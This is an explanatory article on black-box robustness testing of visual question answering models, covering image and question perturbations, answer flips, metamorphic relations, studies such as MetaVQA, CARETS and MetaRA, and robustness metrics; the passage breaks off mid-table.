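# Black-box robustness testing of visual question answering models under question and image perturbations

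## What is a visual question answering model, and what makes a test of it black-box?

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a natural-language question about it, such as a photograph of a pizza and "How many slices of pizza are there?", and returns an answer, usually a word or a short phrase. Researchers have used VQA as a benchmark since the mid-2010s, partly because short answers are easy to mark and partly because blind people could use it to ask a phone about their surroundings. Most systems that do the task today are vision-language models (VLMs), general-purpose models that take images and text as input and write text as output. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini models, and openly downloadable models such as LLaVA and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series.

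In a black-box robustness test, a tester makes small, realistic changes to the image, the question or both, and judges the model only by how its answers change. Each controlled change is called a perturbation, and the changed input is called a variant.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) give a very simple example of such a test in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, an image and the question "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered "yes". They then shifted the image two pixels to the left, wrapping the pixels that fell off one edge around to the other, and the model answered "no". A viewer would barely notice the shift. When they left the image alone and reworded the question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?", the model again answered "no". Neither change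 affected the number of butterflies, so we can tell that at least one of the answers is wrong without counting them. When a model's answer changes like this between the original input and a variant, the change is called a flip.

### From answer lists to free text

Many early VQA models picked their answers from a fixed list, although a few wrote them word by word. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, defined the open-ended task and released a dataset with three questions for each of about 250,000 photographs and drawn scenes. Their best model was a classifier. One network turned the image into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the question. The model multiplied the two lists together, and its final layers picked one of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the data. Those 1,000 covered 82.67% of the answers people had given, and the model could not give any other answer.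 It scored 58.16%, against 83.30% for people.

A VLM isn't limited to a fixed list of answers. It can answer "two", "2", "Yes, there are two" or a whole paragraph, which is useful for users but makes the answers harder to mark.

Most of these models process an input in roughly the same way. First, the software resizes the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels, while the Qwen models from Qwen2-VL onward accept varying sizes. The image encoder then cuts the image into square patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patch in its surroundings, and a small connecting network converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image vectors together with the question and computes a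 probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one).

The last step is decoding, in which the software picks a token, feeds it back in and repeats until the answer is complete. It may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same image and question can get different answers on different tries. Rosenfeld and colleagues normally switched sampling off so that identical inputs would give identical answers.

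The tester controls only the file at the start of this path. A two-pixel shift changes the contents of nearly every patch, although a person sees the same picture. But if LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a square photograph from 1,344 pixels wide to 336, the shift becomes half a pixel. The tester can't calculate this for a commercial model because the preprocessing behind its interface is not observable, as Duan, Lin and Yang note in *VLTest* (2026), a paper on a black-box testing tool for VLMs.

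### The standard score

Open-ended answers need a marking rule that tolerates some disagreement, because people disagree. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to every question, each from a different person, and found 2.70 distinct answers per photograph question on average. Their rule gives full marks to any answer that at least three people gave:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

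To keep machine scores consistent with human ones, the official procedure applies the formula to each of the ten possible groups of nine annotators and averages the results. If exactly one of the ten people gave an answer, the nine groups that include that person each yield 1/3 and the remaining group yields 0, so the average is 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.6 for two matching people, 0.9 for three, and 1.0 for four or more, which matches the scale in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018).

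Suppose nine of ten people shown a photograph of a living room wrote "couch" and the tenth wrote "sofa". A model answers "couch" on the original and "sofa" on a slightly blurred copy. Its score falls from 1.0 to 0.3, although both answers are correct. If nobody had written "sofa", the score would have fallen to zero.

This happens with real questions too. Jolly and colleagues reproduce one about how someone is cutting vegetables, to which four people answered "diced", two "cubed" and two "squares". A model that moves from "diced" to "cubed" loses 0.4, so a fall in the score does not establish an error. In another of their examples, most people answered "no", but enough answered "yes" for either answer to earn full marks. A model could switch from "no" to "yes" on that question without changing its score, so a steady score does not establish that the answer stayed the same.

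The official code removes some harmless variation before it compares answers. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it converts answers to lower case, drops articles and most punctuation, and changes number words to digits, so that "Two" matches "2". Plurals remain a problem. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that exact matching may mark "dog" as wrong when the reference answer is "dogs". Agrawal and colleagues considered looser matching by word similarity, but the similarity measures of the time tended to group "left" with "right", so such matching could accept the opposite of the correct answer.

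Duan and colleagues flagged a VQA answer whenever fewer than four of the ten annotators had given it, then had a separate VLM judge the flagged answers. The judge found 3.2% of them correct, including synonyms. That share is small, but both models tested were fine-tuned for the task, which teaches a model to answer in the annotators' brief style. A wordier general-purpose VLM would probably fail the matching rule more often.

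### What the tester can get at

"Black-box" describes the tester's access to the model, so the same open model can undergo both black-box and white-box tests. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) groups methods for making machine-learning models fail according to the information each method uses, and the same grouping applies to VQA.

| What the tester has | What the tester can do with it |
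|---|---|
| The answer only | Change the input and see whether the answer changes |
| The answer and its scores (probabilities) | Also see how near the answer is to changing, and steer the search for failures accordingly |
| A similar model with open weights | Compute a damaging input on that model and try it on the target (a transfer attack) |
| The target's full weights | Use gradients to compute which changes to the pixels would do most damage |

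A test is black-box if it uses only the model's answers, with or without scores. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term for attackers who can query a model but know little or nothing else about it, and the queries may return outputs such as labels and confidence values. A test that uses the target model's weights is white-box. In a transfer attack, the attacker has white-box access to one model but only black-box access to the target. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) classifies these attacks as black-box.

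Scores give a tester more information than answers alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues also recorded the model's probabilities on the butterfly question, which varied widely from one small shift to the next instead of staying near 0.5. A tester who saw only "yes" or "no" could not have distinguished these large changes from tiny ones that crossed the threshold.

Often, though, a tester sees only the model's answer. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private, and they decide what their interface returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* observed in 2017 that real applications rarely expose scores. Some services now do, but only a test that works from answers alone can run on every service.

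The other reason is that scores from different architectures may not be comparable, even when the tester has them. Duan and colleagues' main experiment used two VQA models, BEiT-3 and PaliGemma. BEiT-3 is a classifier that assigns a probability to each possible answer and always gives the one with the highest score. PaliGemma writes its answer token by token and can write one answer while giving another a higher score. When Duan and colleagues used scores to analyse the failures they had found, they left out the PaliGemma failures in which a reference answer scored higher than the written answer. They could count wrong answers the same way for both models.

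Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, took this further. They tested seven models on CLEVR, a collection of questions about computer-generated scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders. Most of the models worked from pixels, one worked from a symbolic list of the objects, and two assembled a small program for each question. Mouselinos and colleagues trained another network to rearrange the objects so as to cause mistakes, and an automatic check discarded any scene in which the correct answer had changed. The test required no gradients, no probabilities and no access to the image as the model received it. The rearranged scenes fooled models that had looked about as good as people on the ordinary questions. (Moving the furniture around is a larger change than a two-pixel shift, so this is evidence about how far answers alone can take a tester, and less about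 small perturbations.)

### Robustness, clean accuracy and hard questions

A VQA model is robust to a perturbation if its answers respond to the change as they should. Usually the answer should stay the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues hold that a reliable model gives the same answer when the image shifts by a few pixels or the question is reworded without changing its meaning. But some perturbations change the correct answer, as when a picture is turned upside down and the question is "Is the squirrel climbing up?" A test therefore needs a rule for how the answer should behave under each kind of change, which software testers call a metamorphic relation. "Small and realistic" perturbations are those that occur without anyone trying to break the model, such as a crop, slight compression or a typing error. They exclude pixel patterns that an attacker has computed from the model's weights.

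Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed inputs, does not measure robustness. Agrawal and colleagues tested a baseline that answers "yes" to every question. It scored 29.66% overall and 70.81% on yes/no questions, and it would pass any test that only checked for changed answers, because its answer never changes. Two models can also have the same clean accuracy but differ in robustness. Suppose each answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, but a two-pixel shift changes five of the first model's answers and thirty of the second's. The second model is less robust to that shift, which their clean accuracy does not show.

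VQA researchers have also used "robustness" to mean performance on new questions that people write to be hard. The best historical example is the dataset in *Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021). A crowd worker looked at an image and wrote a question, a model answered immediately, and the worker judged the answer. If it was definitely wrong, the worker supplied the right one and nine other people answered the question too. Otherwise, the worker tried again, up to five times. Li and colleagues ran three rounds, retraining the models on the collected questions in between, and gathered 243,000 questions about 37,900 images. Workers needed 1.6 tries per image on average, and the retraining did not make their job noticeably harder.

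Four models trained on standard data scored 18.8% to 20.6% on the resulting test set, compared with 67.6% to 73.8% on VQA v2, the usual benchmark. Adding the new questions to the training data raised the scores to only 22.8% to 24.8%.

Part of this apparent collapse comes from how the questions were selected. The validation and test sets contain only questions that a model had already answered wrongly. During collection, workers wrote questions intended to make the model fail, and judged its answers wrong on 50.9% of them. The rest went into the training set, so they could not raise any model's test score. Selection doesn't explain the whole drop, because BUTD, one of the four models tested, played no part in the collection and did just as badly. Still, the 20% figure is not an estimate of how these models would do on difficult questions in general, and the models are several generations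 older than current VLMs. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a separate dataset built in much the same way, called AdVQA, which is easy to confuse with Li and colleagues' AVQA.

A newly written question also has no original to compare it with. If a model miscounts the windows in a photograph, it may be bad at counting, and Li and colleagues found their models weak at counting and reasoning. A perturbation test compares the model's answers to the original and perturbed inputs. With sampling off, the tester can attribute a changed answer to the perturbation, because nothing else differs between the two inputs.

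Hard questions can still serve as the original inputs in a robustness test. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran much of their study on NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 samples. It pairs each simple-looking question with two images that have different correct answers, so a model that ignores the image can't get both right. The researchers shifted, padded and rotated the images and counted how often the answers changed.

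## When does a changed answer count as a failure?

VQA benchmarks include human answers for the original questions and photographs, but not for the perturbed versions. A tester can reuse the original answers only if the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. Suppose a photograph shows five people, one at the edge, and the question is "How many people are there?" If a crop cuts out the person at the edge, the correct answer becomes "four". A model that answers "five" for the original and "four" for the crop has changed its answer but is correct both times.

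A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a reference answer, a rule, a person or another model. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one takes too much time or money. Some fields, such as underwater robotics, have few labelled images, so *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) relies on rules instead of labels.

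### Metamorphic relations

A tester who can't label a variant can still state how its answer should compare with the answer to the original. The usual example is the sine function. Because $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ for every $x$, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 2.37 can tell that a program has a bug if it returns clearly different values for $\sin(2.37)$ and $\sin(\pi - 2.37)$.

This rule is a metamorphic relation, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define as a relation among two or more inputs and their outputs that must hold if the system is correct. In symbols, the tester runs a system $f$ on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and checks whether

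$$R(x_1, \dots, x_n, f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

holds. At least one input is an original, and the tester constructs the others from it. In VQA, each input is an image with a question, and the rule depends on the perturbation.

| Perturbation | How the answer should behave |
|---|---|
| Reword the question without changing its meaning | Stays the same |
| Replace "Are there any apples?" with "Are there no apples?" | Switches between "yes" and "no" |
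| Cover one of the sheep when the question is how many sheep there are | Falls by one |
| Mirror the image when the question is whether the dog is on the left or the right | Switches between "left" and "right" |
| Reorder the options of a multiple-choice question | The letter changes, but the chosen option stays the same |

Breaking a rule reveals a fault, but a model can follow every rule tested and still give wrong answers. The always-"yes" baseline passes every paraphrase test but fails every negation test, so it helps to include both rules where the answer should stay the same and rules where it should change. *Evaluating VQA Models’ Consistency* tested LLaVA and MM-CoT with rewording and reordered options, and found that both often gave inconsistent answers despite high accuracy.

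### MetaVQA

*Perception Matters* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced MetaVQA, which generates questions and needs no human answers to them. An object detector first lists the objects in a photograph and their properties. A program then generates questions about the total number of two kinds of object, such as "What is the total number of people and giraffes?", or of one kind with either of two properties, such as standing giraffes and lying giraffes. It sometimes includes objects that aren't in the picture, which should add zero to the total. It also generates yes/no questions about whether something is present.

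Next, the program changes the question, the image or both. It can cut the photograph into vertical strips, but only where this wouldn't split an object. It can also paste in an extra object or cover one with a white patch, if the added object or patch doesn't overlap anything else. For these image changes, Yuan and colleagues used the outlines that came with the photograph collection, which are more dependable than those predicted by a detector.

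The table covers two of the ten models tested, GridFeat+MoViE (which won the 2020 VQA Challenge) and ViLBERT. It gives the share of tests in which each model broke the rule.

| Relation | Rule | GridFeat+MoViE | ViLBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | People and giraffes together = people + giraffes | 95.0% | 23.9% |
| Reordering | "People and giraffes" and "giraffes and people" get the same count | 24.1% | 8.8% |
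| Reversion | "Is there any giraffe?" and "Is there no giraffe?" get opposite answers | 68.8% | 98.7% |
| Cutting | The answers for the strips combine to give the answer for the whole | 37.0% | 1.8% |
| Insertion | Adding an object outside the question changes nothing | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Removal | Covering an object outside the question changes nothing | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| Removal+ | Covering one of the counted objects lowers the count by one | 88.1% | 99.7% |

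Yuan and colleagues found that ViLBERT and similar models answered "0" to most counting questions. These answers pass additive checks because 0 = 0 + 0, which helps explain why ViLBERT looks much better than the champion on most rows. To catch this, they added the Removal+ relation, which these answers fail because 0 does not equal 0 + 1.

Yuan and colleagues report that MetaVQA exposed over 4.9 million erroneous answers. That number is the total of broken rules across all ten models and all seven relations. There were about 24 million tests, so models broke the rule in about 20% of them. The total isn't a count of distinct mistakes, because one wrong answer can break several rules. If a model miscounts the people and giraffes in the original photograph, that answer may cause failures in the partition, reordering, cutting and insertion tests. A broken rule also doesn't always identify which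 answer is wrong. A partition test compares three answers, and a failure shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

A few of the rules can also fail when a model answers every question correctly. To split a question about people, the program picks two actions at random, and Yuan and colleagues give "walking" and "reading" as an example. Someone who reads while walking belongs in both groups but should count only once in the total, so the parts add up to more than the whole. It is unclear how often this happened, but it can't explain most of the partition failures. In a closer look at Oscar, one of the better models, the rule failed in over half of the tests even when neither of the counted things was in the picture and every answer should have been zero.

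The 20% figure is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores could not keep simple counts consistent. It doesn't estimate how often these models failed their users, since few people ask for the total number of fences and sheep.

### CARETS

MetaVQA can show that a set of answers is inconsistent, but usually not which answer is wrong. Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, solved this by starting from images that people had already described in detail. Annotators had recorded the objects, their attributes and their relations in 10,696 photographs. A program used these records to fill in nearly 200 question templates, so it knew the correct answer to each question it wrote. It produced over 190,000 pairs, each consisting of an original and a slightly changed version, for six capabilities:

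- Rewording: "What color is the bottle on the shelf, white or blue?" becomes "Does the color of the bottle on the shelf seem more white or blue?"
- General and specific terms: "a green jacket" becomes "any green clothes".
- Order: "a van or a truck" becomes "a truck or a van".
- Irrelevant surroundings: the program blurs, masks or crops away everything except the objects in the question.
- Opposites: "Is the wood table short?" becomes "Is the wood table long?"
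- Negation: "Are there any apples?" becomes "Are there no apples?"

The answer should stay the same in the first four tests and change in the last two. The rule for general and specific terms depends on the correct answer, so a tester needs to know that answer to apply the rule safely. If the picture shows a woman jogging, it also shows a person jogging, so "yes" to the specific question implies "yes" to the general one. The reverse does not hold, because the jogger may be a man. "No" to the general question implies "no" to the specific one, but not the other way around.

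Each model gets three scores. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Self-consistency is the share of pairs in which the two answers relate to each other as expected, whether or not they are correct. Comprehensive accuracy is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct.

The negation results show why it helps to have all three. LXMERT, the strongest of the six models tested, mostly gave the same answer with and without the "no". It gave opposite answers in only 28.1% of pairs and got both answers right in 17.0%. Because the correct answers in a pair are opposite, giving the same answer twice gets one of them right, so LXMERT still answered 52.3% of the negation questions correctly. A model that guessed would have similar accuracy, but it would give opposite answers in about half the pairs.

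Jimenez and colleagues then retrained LXMERT with 95,000 extra questions from the same templates. Its comprehensive accuracy on negation rose from 17.0% to 83.6%, while its accuracy on the ordinary benchmark stayed at about 70.6%. The ordinary benchmark had registered neither the weakness nor the improvement. (The result also means that a model can do well on CARETS because it has practised on the templates.)

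They also gave a sample of the questions to crowd workers, five per question, who could answer "ambiguous". The majority answer matched the program's answer for 86% of the rewording questions and 78% of the negation questions. The mismatches probably come from both human mistakes and faults in some of the questions and generated answers. The workers earned $0.50 for a batch of 24 questions, four of which were checks on the workers. At that rate, five human answers for each of MetaVQA's 2.4 million tests would have cost about $300,000, while using a rule costs almost nothing.

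### MetaRA

The models in both studies are several years old. *MetaRA* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and one built on GPT-4o. It ran 18 systems on questions that need encyclopaedic knowledge and 13 on questions that require reading text in images. Each of its four relations changes both the wording of the question and the image, and the answer should stay the same.

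| Change to the image | Failure rate, knowledge questions | Failure rate, text-reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, slight rotation or scaling | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Colour, texture or parts of an object (a mirror flip for text-heavy images) | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| New background or artistic style | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| Added captions, labels or watermarks | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Averaged over relations, the rates for individual systems ranged from 5.8% to 12.5% on knowledge questions and from 8.0% to 14.4% on text-reading questions. LLaVA-1.5 had the highest rate on both. Because the question and the image always change together, the rates don't show which change caused a failure.

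These numbers may be unreliable. Xu and colleagues describe MetaRA as working without ground-truth answers, yet they define a model as robust only if all its answers match the ground truth. They define the failure rate as the share of variants that the model answers wrongly, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. Their main tables have a column for each dataset that is labelled as failure rates, but the figures look like ordinary accuracies, with LLaVA-1.5 at about 16% on one of the knowledge datasets. A model that gets 16% of the original questions right can't also get nearly 90% of the variants right. Perhaps they counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

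They also appear to have given the model the original and its variants in one sequence, and to have tried several orders. A model could then repeat its earlier answer, which would make it look more robust than it is.

Xu and colleagues also reran MetaVQA's relations on newer models. Four models violated them in 21.6% to 28.7% of cases on a knowledge dataset, and five did so in 26.3% to 37.2% of cases on a text-reading dataset. They state that MetaVQA and MetaRA rank the models identically, but the MetaRA figures they published don't produce the same ranking as MetaVQA. The rerun still suggests that the problem MetaVQA found in 2021 persists.

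### Where the rules break

Counting a changed answer as a failure assumes that the perturbation did not change the correct answer. Paraphrases can violate this assumption. One of MetaRA's examples turns "What object in the photo is used for transportation?" into "What object in the picture can be used for traveling?" If the photo shows a suitcase next to a bicycle, the new question has an extra correct answer. Negated questions can be ambiguous. In everyday English, "no" in reply to "Are there no apples?" may mean either that there are none or that there are some, which may partly explain why people did worst on these questions. Jimenez and colleagues limited such problems by writing templates and checking the list of antonyms by hand. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a language model to write their paraphrases, which gives more varied wording but less control over the meaning.

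Rotations and mirror flips change answers that depend on direction. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed questions that a rotation could affect, such as "Is the ball on the left blue?", separately from those it could not, such as "Is there an elephant in the room?". For a mirror flip, the tester can instead expect "left" to become "right".

Failures are harder to judge when the question is about text in the image. Xu and colleagues show a mirrored book cover with the title *Vermont Beautiful*. The model answered "TNOMREV LUFITUAEB", which they counted as a failure, although it had read the letters in the order in which they appeared. A person would probably recognise the mirror image and give the real title, so counting this as a failure is reasonable if the tester wants the title but not if they want a transcription. The added captions cause a similar problem, since a question about the text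 in an image may have a new correct answer once the image contains more text. This may account for some of the 13.5%. Xu and colleagues don't describe any human check that the original answers were still correct.

Cropping an image can remove the evidence needed to answer the question. Rosenfeld and colleagues cropped at most 16 pixels from each side, which they say kept the necessary content in the vast majority of images, but not all. Jimenez and colleagues used the annotated outlines to keep every object mentioned in the question. Even so, the crowd workers' majority answer was consistent in only 89.0% of the cropped pairs, compared with 96.6% of the reworded ones. People use an object's surroundings to recognise it, especially when it is small.

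Filtering helps but doesn't remove the problem. Before testing, Duan and colleagues discarded variants that were likely to change the expected answer. Their oracle then confirmed only 81.7% of the apparent failures among the remaining variants.

### Marking free-text answers

Even if the expected answer is unchanged, the tester has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing questions with fixed options or asking for a single word or phrase, and then ignoring capital letters, spaces and final full stops. Comparing strings works well for "yes" and "no", but for open answers it would still count a change from "couch" to "sofa" as a flip.

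Looser string-matching rules produce other errors. In a diagram of how MetaRA works, the expected answer is "bike" and the sample answers include "bicycle", "mountain bike" and "motorbike". An exact match rejects all three. If the photograph shows a pedal bike, a rule that accepts any answer containing "bike" wrongly accepts "motorbike" and rejects "bicycle".

*VRPTEST* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tests how VLMs respond to marks and instructions drawn on images, used a language model to extract the short answer from each long response. In a trial on 200 examples, it extracted the right text more than 97% of the time. But a flip involves two answers, so if 3% of extractions fail independently, almost 6% of pairs contain at least one bad extraction. That is large compared with MetaRA's failure rates, which are about 6% to 14%. For a task in which the model had to write code for a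 table, *VRPTEST* accepted any answer with a BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with the reference, above 0.8, so a long table with one wrong number could pass.

Human markers understand synonyms, but they are slow and they disagree, as the CARETS sample shows. A judge model also handles synonyms and costs less. When Duan and colleagues compared their automated oracle with human labels, 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures it had confirmed were real, depending on the comparison. These figures don't show how many real failures the oracle missed. A VLM judge that sees the perturbed image may also misread it in the same way as the model under test.

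### How much a flip proves

A raw count of flips can overstate the number of failures, because a perturbation can change the question's meaning or remove the evidence needed to answer it, and two differently worded answers can be synonyms. But when two inputs share a single correct answer, as in the butterfly example, two different answers can't both be right. Some questions have more than one defensible answer, such as whether a particular vehicle is a van or a truck. A flip between truly equivalent inputs therefore shows that the model made an error or that the question is ambiguous.

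The CARETS results give a rough idea of how much ambiguity matters. When Jimenez and colleagues reworded questions, LXMERT's answers were inconsistent in 16.2% of pairs, and the majority answers of five people were inconsistent in 3.4%. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to explain most of LXMERT's flips, although a majority vote is steadier than any one person's answers. When they obscured the surroundings, the rates were 21.4% for LXMERT and 11.0% for people. The objection is much stronger here, because people looking at the same images were inconsistent about half as often as LXMERT.

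Counting flips also misses errors. On the reworded questions, 32.2% of LXMERT's answers were wrong, but only 16.2% of the pairs were inconsistent. Since an inconsistent pair must contain at least one wrong answer, a tester who knew only that rate could conclude only that at least 8.1% of all answers were wrong. In 21.9% of pairs, LXMERT gave the same wrong answer twice, which comparing its answers could not reveal. So for equivalent inputs with fixed answer options, a flip count is more likely to understate a model's errors than to overstate them.

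A flip can also have causes other than the perturbation. Zheng and colleagues note that a language model's output can vary between identical runs even with sampling switched off, because of differences in hardware and software. Commercial services may not let the tester switch sampling off. For the web version of GPT-4V, Li and colleagues ran each VRPTEST question several times and took the majority answer. A tester can also estimate how many flips to expect without a perturbation by running the unchanged original repeatedly and counting how often its answer changes.

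## How are the answers turned into a robustness score?

A test produces a table of answers with a row for each question, a column for the original and a column for each variant. To compare models, researchers have to reduce this table to a few numbers, which they do in different ways. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a guide to VLMs, describes robustness metrics for VQA as not yet standardised.

The table below is invented. None of its perturbations changes the correct answer, and a cross marks each wrong answer.

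| Question | Correct answer | Original | Shifted image | Blurred image | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it raining? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. How many cups are there? | two | two | three ✗ | two | three ✗ |
| 3. What colour is the car? | red | red | red | brown ✗ | red |
| 4. Is the door open? | no | yes ✗ | no | no | no |
| 5. What animal is on the sofa? | dog | cat ✗ | cat ✗ | cat ✗ | fox ✗ |
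| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

### Accuracy drop and relative drop

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the perturbed inputs, in percentage points:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{perturbed}}$$

In the table, the change in accuracy is zero for every perturbation, although the model answered seven of the 15 variants differently from the original. When the image shifts, the model's answer to question 2 goes from right to wrong and its answer to question 4 goes from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same.

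Suppose a perturbation changes $L$ of $N$ answers from right to wrong and $G$ from wrong to right. The accuracy drop is $(L-G)/N$, while the share of questions whose correctness changes is $(L+G)/N$. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of models that write checks for hardware designs, reports both, as well as the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. This last share is one third for every perturbation in the invented table. None of the three measures reflects the change from "cat" to "fox" on question 5, because both answers are wrong.

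The relative drop is the accuracy drop divided by clean accuracy. Falls from 80% to 72% and from 40% to 32% are both eight points, but the relative drops are 10% and 20%. This measure treats zero accuracy as the floor, which is misleading when guessing scores well. A model that falls from 60% to 50% on balanced yes/no questions has a relative drop of only 17%, yet it now does no better than chance. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also tests the model on the question without the image, and that score can serve as a more useful floor.

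*VLM-RobustBench* tests each model under 133 image conditions: 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven changes without severity levels. An average over so many conditions can hide a large drop in one of them. If a model's score dropped one point under 132 of them and 40 points under the other, the average drop would be 1.3 points. The benchmark also reports the largest drop and the share of conditions with a relative drop above 10%.

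The largest drop is partly due to chance, though. Suppose each condition randomly turned, on average, 5% of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. The true drop would be zero for every condition, but the largest of the 133 measured drops would typically be about 2.6 points.

### Flip rate, any-flip rate and entropy

The other approach compares answers with each other. Let $a_{i0}$ be the answer to original question $i$ and $a_{ij}$ the answer to its variant $j$, with $N$ questions and $m$ variants of each. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

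$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[a_{ij}\neq a_{i0}]$$

$$\text{any-flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_{ij}\neq a_{i0}\text{ for at least one }j]$$

The invented model has a flip rate of 7/15, or 47%, and an any-flip rate of 4/5, or 80%. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the flip rate "average instability" and the any-flip rate "instability". In the hardware study, "any-flip rate" means $(L+G)/N$.

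Neither rate depends on which answers are correct. On question 4, all three flips fix a mistake, but they count as much as flips that introduce one. A model can also lower both rates by repeating the same wrong answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied how the order of multiple-choice options affects text-only models. One remedy it tested was to ask each question with the options in a given order and again in reverse, then combine the probabilities. This cut the number of questions with flips by about a third and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that got the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

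Accuracy also limits how many questions can flip, because a question with a single correct answer can't flip without at least one wrong answer. With $K$ answers per question and an average accuracy of $A$ over all of them, the any-flip rate can't exceed $K(1-A)$. A model that gets 95% right over four orderings can flip on at most 20% of questions. Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models flipped less even where this limit had no effect, so the relationship isn't only arithmetic. (They call the any-flip rate the "flip rate".)

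Answer entropy measures how widely the answers to one question are spread. If $p_a$ is the share of answers equal to $a$, counting the original and all its variants, then

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and highest when the answers are split evenly. Unlike the any-flip rate, it distinguishes one stray answer in 28 from a 14–14 split. But it treats the original like any other input. In the invented table, questions 3 and 4 both have three matching answers and one odd one, so their entropy is the same, 0.56 with natural logarithms. Yet only one variant flipped on question 3, while all three flipped on question 4, because the odd answer there was the one to the original input.

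### Why any-flip rates from different studies don't compare

Each extra variant gives a question another chance to flip, so the any-flip rate can only stay the same or rise as a tester adds variants. If each variant flipped independently with probability $f$, the any-flip rate for $m$ variants would be $1-(1-f)^m$. For a flip rate of 7%:

| Variants per question | Any-flip rate if flips are independent |
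|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 27 | 86% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 27 altered versions of each image. The answer changed on 7% of the altered versions (the flip rate), and 36% of questions had at least one flip (the any-flip rate). If flips were independent and equally likely on every question, the any-flip rate would be 1 − 0.93^27 = 86%, so the flips are concentrated on some of the questions. The average was 27 × 0.07 = 1.9 flips per question, or about five per affected question.

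Several things could explain this. Some questions may be harder for the model, so many small changes alter its answer. Similar variants, such as shifts of 12 and 16 pixels, may have the same effect. Because every variant is compared with the same original answer, one unusual original answer can make all 27 variants count as flips.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave text-only models five paraphrases of each question and found that, on average, 15% to 30% of questions got more than one answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate was higher, at 36%, but it had 27 chances to change its answer instead of five, so the text-only models may not be steadier.

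A tester can put two studies on the same footing by drawing the same number of variants from each. If $c$ of a question's $n$ variants flipped, the chance that a random set of $m$ contains at least one flip is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}$$

and the average over questions is the any-flip rate to expect with $m$ variants. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the published 7% and 36% imply a rate of at most about 25% with five random variants. This corrects for the number of variants, but the perturbations also have to be of the same kind and strength.

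### Worst-variant accuracy and the consensus score

A stricter measure counts a question as correct only if the model answers the original and every variant correctly. Only question 1 passes in the invented table, so this worst-variant accuracy is 20%. Some papers instead report accuracy under the perturbation where it is lowest, as *VLM-RobustBench* does for its largest drop. Every column in the table has 60% accuracy, so this measure gives 60%.

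*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics for multiple-choice tests of language models, partly by how closely they were linked to changes in the models' answers. A metric called worst accuracy had the strongest association. But a score that requires every answer to be correct depends on the number of variants, as the any-flip rate does, so a tester can always lower it by adding more.

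The consensus score offers a range of strictness. Shah, Chen and colleagues, in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, introduced it with VQA-Rephrasings, a dataset that adds three human-written rewordings to each of about 40,000 questions. For a question with $n$ phrasings, the tester takes every possible subset of $k$ phrasings and calculates the share of subsets in which all the answers are correct. If the model answers $c$ phrasings correctly, this share is

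$$CS(k)=\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose there are four phrasings and the model answers three correctly.

| Subset size $k$ | Number of subsets | Subsets with every answer correct | $CS(k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
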